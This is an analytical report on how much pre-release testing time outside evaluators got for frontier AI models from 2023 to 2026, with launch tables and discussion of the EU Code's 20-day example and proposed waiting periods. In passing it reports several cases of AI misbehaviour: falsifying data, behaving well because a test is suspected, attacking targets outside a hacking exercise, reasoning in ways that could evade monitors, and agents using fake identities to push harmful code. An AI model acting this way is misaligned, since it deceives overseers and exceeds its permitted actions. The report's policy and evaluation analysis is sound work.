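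This makes gaps in the later record harder to interpret. METR's list of model reports includes one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September 2026, but none on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may not have offered METR access to Astra, or METR may have been busy with other work.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, is still the only Google model for which miclchen found a stated length of outside access. METR evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in 2025, but this doesn't establish that Google gave METR early access, because METR sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement.

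### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had reached this view the night before, after several days of internal tests. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above "High" for hacking.

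Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The delay may have been a different length, because OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date. If it had planned to launch on 20 August, for example, the delay was two weeks.

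OpenAI held back three kinds of work that summer, and only some of these interruptions affected the launch. The first followed a security incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What it did in the meantime | Effect on Astra's launch |
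|---|---|---|---|
| Some training of its newest models, including Astra | two weeks after the incident | secured and attacked its own research systems, expanded monitoring | not published |
| Astra's release | until 3 September; original date not published | tested the model, built safeguards and tested those | delayed it |
| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | the largest until 28 August | set stricter rules for the training environment | none known |

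OpenAI used the two-week pause almost entirely to build protections. It hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also red-teamed those environments to see whether a model could break out of them, but this was not an evaluation of Astra before public release.

The time spent on testing after 7 August is harder to determine. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "while we strengthened and tested protections", but it has not published how many days it spent on each.

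Some of the work was clearly testing. On 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it said it believed so. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Building a new test takes longer than rerunning an old one.

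The company's security experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without suggesting how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Breaking into the operating system took up to 12 hours. A single attempt at such a task can therefore take more than a day, however quickly the testers work.

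Other work clearly went into building safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to resist requests for help with attacks, and the model refused 91.5 percent of a set of difficult jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also extended its internal monitoring to public use of the model, so automated systems could stop an agent that seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

Much of the remaining time went to both testing and building. OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help with attacks, added protections and continued testing. Because test results led to new protections, which then had to be tested too, it makes little sense to separate testing days from building days, even for someone with the company's calendar.

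One measured part of these searches used about 200,000 hours of processor time, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. A thousand processors could do that in a little over eight days and ten thousand in less than one, so the number of days is a poor measure of the amount of automated testing.

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had slowed the release "to add safety testing". That is true but incomplete, since OpenAI gave at least as much attention to new protections in its own account. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that it was still carrying out a new wave of red teaming.

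### Three days for Apollo

At least one outside evaluator got no more time under the slower schedule. According to the OpenAI system card, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. OpenAI gave no other duration for outside testing in its account of the evaluators' work.

In one of its many tests, Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 attempts, Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing.

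Apollo concluded that it could infer little about the model from the low rates of misbehaviour, because Astra so often suspected a test and there was so little time for testing. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. The same problem may explain why Apollo had wanted new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6.

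UK AISI also said that part of its work lacked depth because time was limited. It found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring. But the institute couldn't complete the tests of Astra acting as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitoring would work in practice.

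In another of the institute's tests, which used simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It did this in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. When OpenAI published the card, UK AISI was still running experiments to find out how much this had influenced Astra's behavior, and OpenAI released the model before they were finished.

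OpenAI did not say how long the other outside tests lasted. SecureBio examined several versions, including one without biological safeguards. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming groups looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. These groups had worked on several earlier OpenAI launches and knew the company's policies and safeguards, so they could probably start useful work sooner than new testers.

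When OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August, it promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra. It has not explained why Apollo got only three days of testing in the four weeks that followed. Apollo may have had to wait for a nearly final version while OpenAI was still changing the model. OpenAI also wanted its testing partners to use stricter security for risky work, which may have taken time to arrange.

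OpenAI released Astra gradually, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September. It said in *GPT‑6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and other customers would get the model over the following days. The public therefore waited a little longer than the launch date implies, but OpenAI published the outside results on the first day.

Later that month OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card. OpenAI did not test Luna against the Critical threshold for biological weapons, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower High threshold. This is a defensible reason for less testing, and readers can check it against the published scores.

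The table lists the outside testing times for the main launches of this period. Testers often had access before testing began or after it ended, so the last two columns can differ.

| Launch | Outside evaluator | Length of testing or access | First access or test to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 28 days |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | two prompt-injection groups | two weeks | not published |
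| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | less than a week | no figure known |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | one week | no figure known |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | three working days | no figure known |
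| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | one week | no figure known |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | less than 12 days; no formal assessment | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | METR | limited window in March | no figure known |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | no figure known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | no figure known | no figure known |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | three days | not published |
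| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | "limited amount of testing time" | not published |

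## Whether fewer days mean weaker testing

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in 2025, while Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra a year later. Comparing these figures is useful only if less time makes testing worse, and how much it does depends on the kind of test.

### Where the days go

Testers use extra time to design tests for a particular model, find faults in those tests and rerun them. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability that a model has. They also expect fewer false positives, because an evaluator who can rerun a test is less likely to report an ability that the model doesn't have. Developers have their own reason to want more time for testing, since rushed testing could hold back a safe model.

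When a developer shortens a testing window, the part that usually suffers most is elicitation, the work of getting better performance out of the model. Suppose setup, checking and reporting take five working days regardless of the window's length. An evaluator with 20 working days then has 15 left for elicitation, and one with eight has three, so a window that is 60 percent shorter leaves 80 percent less time for elicitation. METR and UK AISI both ran out of time before they could tell how capable the o1 models might be.

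Attackers have no release deadline. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), testers should be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. On a separate matter, security against hostile outsiders, the Code describes a group equivalent to ten cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a similar group tried to misuse a released model, testers with one week would need far more people, or knowledge that only the developer has, to match it.

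More computing power can't speed up every test. To fine-tune a model for a dangerous task, staff must gather data, train a copy and test it, and they may have to start again with different data. Studies of people are also slow. When OpenAI measured whether GPT-4o's voice changed people's opinions, it waited a week to ask them again. Testing for unfamiliar dangers can take longest, because someone has to devise the test first. GPT-4's testers found some of its abilities only after two months, and Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

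Results also have to arrive early enough for the developer to act on them. A developer that gets them the night before a launch can do little except cancel it or go ahead. With two more weeks, it could retrain the model or add a safeguard, but the Code would then require it to spend more time reassessing the risk. A week of testing that ends a month before launch can therefore be more useful than a week that ends on launch day, even though the evaluator tests an older version of the model.

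### Ways to save days

OpenAI's main answer to the complaints of April 2025 was automation, which reduces one kind of error, sampling error, in estimates of how often a model misbehaves. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. If the true rate is 10 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.3 after 10,000, and computers can run the attempts in parallel. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra but still ran 10,000 attempts at one test.

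More attempts don't help if the test itself is misleading. Astra suspected it was being tested so often that another 10,000 attempts would have told Apollo little more. Learning more would have required a more realistic test, which takes skilled people and time to design.

The Code treats automated tests as an addition to slower work. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers agree to run "lighter-touch" tests at chosen points throughout a model's life. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations, but developers must also complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

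A short test of a minor update may be as thorough as a long test of a new kind of model, because evaluators can save time by reusing the test plan from a similar model. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, asking only whether it was a small step beyond GPT-5. With the o1 models, METR had to spend much of its time finding a scaffold that suited them.

A developer can also leave less work for the final weeks by testing checkpoints throughout training. The Code does not require it to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If it has run the same biological tests on every checkpoint for months, a few days with the final version may be enough to look for changes. An outside evaluator that first sees the model a week before launch benefits little from that earlier testing unless the developer shares the results. Continuous testing justifies a developer's own short final tests much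 better than it justifies giving outsiders short access.

Better access can make each day more productive. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, and they get minimal information about the model.
- At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information.
- At the highest, they have full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it, and comprehensive information.

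The middle level can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. With these, an evaluator can calculate how likely a short answer is, while an evaluator who sees only the text has to estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears.

However, an evaluator with deeper access may need more days, because fine-tuning a model or studying its internal activity takes longer than sending it prompts. METR had both more information and more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview, so its firmer conclusion about GPT-5 doesn't show that information can replace time.

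Developers must assign staff to oversee longer evaluations and may have to delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow common standards, so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms, which would save days without shortening the testing.

### The 20-day standards

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. In Appendix 3.4, developers who sign it agree to give testing teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. The right amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The specified systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control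 over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

The figure is an example, not a fixed minimum, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs only a week, and an evaluator with a new kind of test could argue for two months. The requirement applies to the developer's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to external evaluators.

The 20 days also include time spent on test design and analysis. The Code covers access to the model in a separate clause, so an evaluator that began designing its tests a week before receiving the model could arguably count that week, in which case 15 business days of access might be enough.

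Developers can do without external evaluators in two situations:

1. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's within a negligible margin, and no known difference between the models may suggest a material increase in risk.
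2. The developer has failed to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. But most frontier models would have difficulty qualifying for the first exception, because companies usually release them when they score higher than earlier ones. The exception better fits cheaper, weaker versions, such as GPT-6 Luna.

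Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies follow, is law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to sign, but the Code only weakly guarantees 20 days, since a signatory can defend a shorter period as appropriate. The EU's AI Office can ask to see key decisions and the reasons for them, but the public can't.

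AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations with no legal force of its own, gives the same number for a narrower set of systems. miclchen quotes it as stating that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for evaluations of "substantially novel systems". That statement would not cover a minor update, whereas under the Code the developer would have to show that the update met the conditions for an exception or needed less time.

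California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets no minimum testing time. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they release a frontier model. The report must cover their assessments of catastrophic risk, their evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027.

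California lawmakers let companies choose their safety practices but required them to disclose the evidence, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer could therefore test a model for two days without breaking any rule on duration. Readers of the developer's report might object, but only if it disclosed how long the tests took.

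### GPT-5 in business days

GPT-5 is a good test of the 20-day figure because METR's access began the day the Code came out and three of the dates are public. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. The table counts the first and last day of each period but excludes the launch day.

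| What is counted | Period | Business days | Compared with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, if it lasted until the launch | 10 July to 6 August | 20 | equal |
| First checkpoint to preliminary results | 10 July to 1 August | 17 | three fewer |
| Testing, in METR's words "three weeks" | exact dates not published | 15 | five fewer |

If METR's access ended with the preliminary results, both access and testing lasted less than 20 days. However, METR may have prepared some tests before 10 July, and it may have kept analysing its results after 1 August. The Code counts both kinds of work, so the evaluation may have met the standard even though METR reported spending only about 15 days on it.

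OpenAI had three full working days between the preliminary results and the launch. That was enough time to postpone the release but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again. So an evaluation can last 20 business days and still leave the developer little time to act on the results.

At the other recent launches with published figures, outside evaluators had less time than in the Code's example, often much less. Some may have needed less because they were testing a modest update with methods they had used before. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, given its hacking ability.

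### Models in use before release

All these comparisons treat public release as the deadline. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach comes from products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because the car isn't on the road until someone buys it.

A powerful model can endanger the public before it is released. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. METR thought some of these dangers could arise even during training. It said testing before release was probably necessary but not sufficient, and recommended that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

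Whether Claude Mythos was tested in time depends on whether the deadline is internal use or public release. Anthropic put the first version into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes, and had still not released the model to the public four months later. METR tested an early version in March, after internal use had begun but months before any public release.

Anthropic held Mythos back for unusually long, so its lag may not be typical. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were, on average, about five points ahead on the chart's capabilities index. This suggests that staff regularly had better models than the public, but a gap in capability can't be converted directly into a number of days.

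AI Futures Notes goes further and argues that delaying only the public release may do harm. The company can use the model to build a more capable successor while the public waits, which keeps widening the gap between what the company has and what outsiders understand. The post's author concedes that the delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and is far from certain about the overall effect. The argument is stronger against long waits than against testing, because a developer could give evaluators their four weeks before its own staff start using the model.

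The Code only partly deals with this problem. Developers who sign it must assess risks throughout a model's life, and they can include a change in who has access among the triggers for a lighter test. But the full assessment, to which the 20-day example applies, is normally due only before the model goes on the market.

### A fixed wait before internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (11 November 2026), annawang proposed a legal waiting period before developers use a model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model version. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, such as those in very long tasks or when many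 copies work together.

The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident, such as ongoing damage caused by another model.

Filing a hash would also show which version the testers had and when the testing period began, which most published testing times leave unclear. The proposal would let developers continue training during the wait, partly because banning this would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. But by the time staff could use the tested version, a newer one would often exist, and it would need its own wait.

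Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a different kind of wait on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes among its principles for legislation embedding evaluators in companies and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

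| Proposal or commitment | Calendar days | Business days | What staff could not do during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang, starting level | 10 | 6 to 8 | use the model for anything except safety testing |
| annawang, possible later level | 90 | about 64 | the same |
| Amodei's recommendation | 60 to 90 | about 43 to 64 | use the model to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 | 10 | use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities |

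In the commitment Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic rules out one use of the new model for 14 days but does not promise to test it during that time. Its staff could use the model for other work from the first day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei has also proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start using a new frontier model internally. That proposal is closer to METR's recommendation.

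Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for slowing the development of dangerous AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

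That result is disappointing for anyone who wants a long slowdown, but it makes a wait for testing look more acceptable. Sixty calendar days would give evaluators about twice the Code's 20 business days and set progress back by about four months. For a company that waited alone, four months could still be its whole lead. Constantin quotes Amodei calling even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is asking Congress to slow the whole industry.

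## A break in 2025 or an earlier decline

The time a group of testers had before release has been published or leaked for 15 launches between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most of the figures appear in a 2026 compilation by Michael Chen, who blogs as miclchen. Chen had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers to check the original sources for anything they need verified. The compilation omits launches without a stated duration, and Chen warns that those it includes may not represent the industry.

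Its figures for METR agree with OpenAI's system cards and METR's own reports. The testing lengths for the British and American institutes' work on Claude models, for SecureBio and for Gemini are based on Chen's quotations from company documents.

The compilation ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the two later entries come from other sources. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

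In the table, "access" means an access window, and "evaluation" means the time a group's work took from start to finish, which may include days of waiting.

| Launch | Whose window | Clock | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | training to launch | just over seven months | OpenAI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | unnamed outside groups | access | "a number of weeks" | miclchen |
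| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | outside red teamers | red teaming | about ten weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | catastrophic-risk tests | one week or nine days | *Washington Post*, *Fortune* |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | outside red teamers | red teaming | about six weeks | OpenAI |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | access | 14 days with the early version, 6 with o1-preview itself | OpenAI |
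| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | access | 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | evaluation | most of it in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | access | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | evaluation | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI, miclchen |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | unnamed testers | access | less than a week | *Financial Times* |
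| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | evaluation | three weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | two prompt-injection groups | red teaming | two weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Microsoft | red teaming | "several weeks" | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | access | less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | evaluation | two weeks | METR |
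| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | evaluation | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | access | one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | evaluation | three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | access | one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | access | less than 12 days | miclchen |
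| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | evaluation | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | evaluation | three days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by 9 September 2026 | UK AISI | access | none | Ticong |

Four readings of this record are possible, and each predicts something different:

- **A drop in 2025.** The same group would have clearly less time after January 2025 than before.
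- **A steady decline from 2023.** On any one clock, almost every window would be shorter than the one before it.
- **An early fall.** Windows would shrink between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then stay short and vary without a direction.
- **No visible trend.** The answer would depend on which evaluator, clock and starting point one chose.

### METR's time with OpenAI's models

METR is the only evaluator with published testing periods for one company's models from both before and after January 2025. In order of launch, it had 14 days with OpenAI's o1-preview models, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 21 with GPT-5 and 14 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

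The four windows from 2025 average just over 14 days, almost exactly what METR had for o1-preview in September 2024. METR's time halved within six months, between o1-preview and GPT-4.5. Those two launches were the only evidence available in March 2025, and the next two reversed the drop.

A steady decline fits the five windows even less well. They make ten pairs of an earlier and a later launch, and in a steady decline the later window would be shorter in all ten. It is shorter in three, longer in six and the same length in one. Using METR's own figure of three weeks for o3 barely changes the count. If the series starts instead with the six days METR had with o1-preview itself, the later window is longer in eight of the ten pairs.

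These five figures mix access time with evaluation time, so differences of a day or two aren't meaningful. OpenAI also provided different amounts of information in different windows. But the series ends where it started, and neither problem could be hiding a large decline.

The length of METR's testing window for the full o1, released in December 2024, could reveal a break in 2025, but nobody has published it. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", although the o3 window was its longest published one at that point. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also compared METR's time with o3 unfavourably with its work on earlier models. The o1-preview and GPT-4.5 windows were no longer than o3's, so the comparison is most likely with the full o1.

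If METR had five weeks with o1, its average testing window would be about 25 days before 2025 and 14 days afterwards, and a drop in 2025 would look real. But METR published its full account of o1 eight weeks after the launch, so some of that work may have come after release and wouldn't count towards the window.

The series ends in November 2025. METR did not say how long it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it is also unclear which date should count as the model's release. R&D World reports that OpenAI opened the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June, while Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July. The 13-day gap is nearly as long as METR's whole evaluation of Codex-Max.

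### UK AISI's time with Claude models

The British institute did get less time to test. It had at most five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5, three with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1.

All four figures date from September 2025 or later, so they can't show whether anything changed in January 2025. UK AISI tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the length of its access to the first is unknown, and US AISI and UK AISI described their access to the second only as "a limited period". If that period was four weeks, UK AISI lost most of its testing time at some point in the following year, but if it was four days, UK AISI had slightly more time with Sonnet 4.5.

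CAISI had a week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while UK AISI's testing time fell by half between the two models. Anthropic therefore did not shorten every outside tester's window for Opus 4.6, and UK AISI's shorter time may reflect when it received the model or how many staff it had free.

The refusal over Mythos 5.1 was a bigger change. It was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Neither side gave a reason for the refusal.

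Lack of time is only one possible reason. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, mostly with the previous model, Mythos 5. Ticong reports that one agent used made-up identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls, so it may have kept Mythos 5.1 back for security reasons.

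Nationality could also have been a factor, since only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it.

Later in September, the press reported that the institute would miss out on another Anthropic model and a new OpenAI model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. If both companies now intend to exclude the institute, that change began in autumn 2026, well after the supposed break in 2025.

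Some testers complained to Axios in July 2026 that they were getting only days to test models, when they used to get weeks. Apollo's three days with Astra and UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 fit that complaint. The testers didn't say when they used to get weeks, so we can't tell from their account when testing time began to shrink.

### Red teaming and the early fall

Red teaming gives the best evidence that testing times were already falling in 2024. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about 32 weeks before launch. Red teamers had about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its release and six with o1-preview. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI mostly reused old prompts instead of running a new round of human attacks.

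The first of those figures is an upper limit, because recruitment may have begun well before anyone had access. The three models also needed different amounts of testing. GPT-4 was much more capable than any model the public had used, whereas GPT-4o roughly matched its predecessor on text and added speech.

The series of red-teaming durations ends with o1-preview, because OpenAI reported durations for only parts of GPT-5's red-teaming. It published the total hours of work for GPT-5 but not for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the totals can't be compared, and OpenAI may have done more work in fewer weeks.

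Evidence outside red teaming also gives some support to an early decline. ARC, the group that became METR, tested GPT-4 before release for an unpublished length of time, but no outside evaluator is known to have tested GPT-4o before its release. However long ARC had, known external access fell to zero between the two launches, then returned four months later with o1-preview.

The decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o can't be calculated from the other two measures. The time from training to launch was about seven months for GPT-4 and could have been anything up to seven and a half months for GPT-4o. OpenAI spent one week on catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, but there is no comparable figure for GPT-4 because the company hadn't yet written the framework that required those tests.

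METR's series fits the second half of this reading well, because its testing windows are short and show no trend. An early decline is therefore the explanation that fits most of the entries up to the end of 2025, though only red teaming gives any idea of its size.

### What GPT-4 does to the comparison

The largest reported declines depend on including GPT-4 and on comparing testing times that were measured differently. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, compares "6+ months" for GPT-4 with "less than 1 week" for o3 and calculates a reduction of more than 95 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Using OpenAI's figure of 15 days for METR's work on o3 would give a reduction of about 92 percent, which would be meaningless for the same reason.

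The table shows how much the choice of figures matters.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | Later figure | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's whole effort and o3's shortest window | six months | less than a week | down by more than 96 percent |
| Red teaming, GPT-4o and o1-preview | ten weeks | six weeks | down by 40 percent |
| UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | five working days | three working days | down by 40 percent |
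| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | one week | one week | none |
| METR, early o1-preview and Codex-Max | 14 days | 14 days | none |
| METR, o1-preview itself and Codex-Max | 6 days | 14 days | more than doubled |
| METR, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 7 days | 21 days | tripled |

If GPT-4 is excluded, no company or evaluator on record went from months of testing to days. The only remaining figures above a month are for red teaming in 2024. Apart from Gemini's vague "number of weeks", the longest remaining window for an outside evaluator is METR's with GPT-5. That window came four months after the press reported that testing time had collapsed.

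Comparing the published testing times by year is misleading because what they measure changed in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI described its work on GPT-4 as one long project, and nobody published an evaluator's dates. In September 2024, system cards and evaluators' reports began to give the dates or length of a single group's work. The published times would therefore fall from months to days even if every tester had the same amount of time throughout.

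GPT-4 belongs in the red-teaming comparison, where testing time is measured in roughly the same way for each model, but not as the first entry in METR's series. Dropping it entirely would go too far, because it is the only launch in the record at which testers are known to have found dangerous capabilities after two months of work, and the experts who tested it did start early.

### Washington, Paris and the renamed institute

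A break in early 2025 would fit a political story, because the American government turned away from AI safety at about that time.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results, and it called for guidelines for such tests, but it set no minimum testing time. While it was in force, OpenAI ran GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests in about a week and gave METR six days with o1-preview, and neither would have violated the order.

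Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had never guaranteed testers any amount of time, so revoking it could have shortened testing only indirectly, by signalling to companies that the government would not object to shorter tests.

The American institute dates from the same period as the order. A member of its early staff told Lawfare that the government announced it in November 2023, set it up the following February, and included testing models before deployment in its mandate. The institute got access to models through voluntary agreements, which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements outlasted the order, and OpenAI still gave the institute early access to o3 in the spring of 2025, according to the OpenAI system card.

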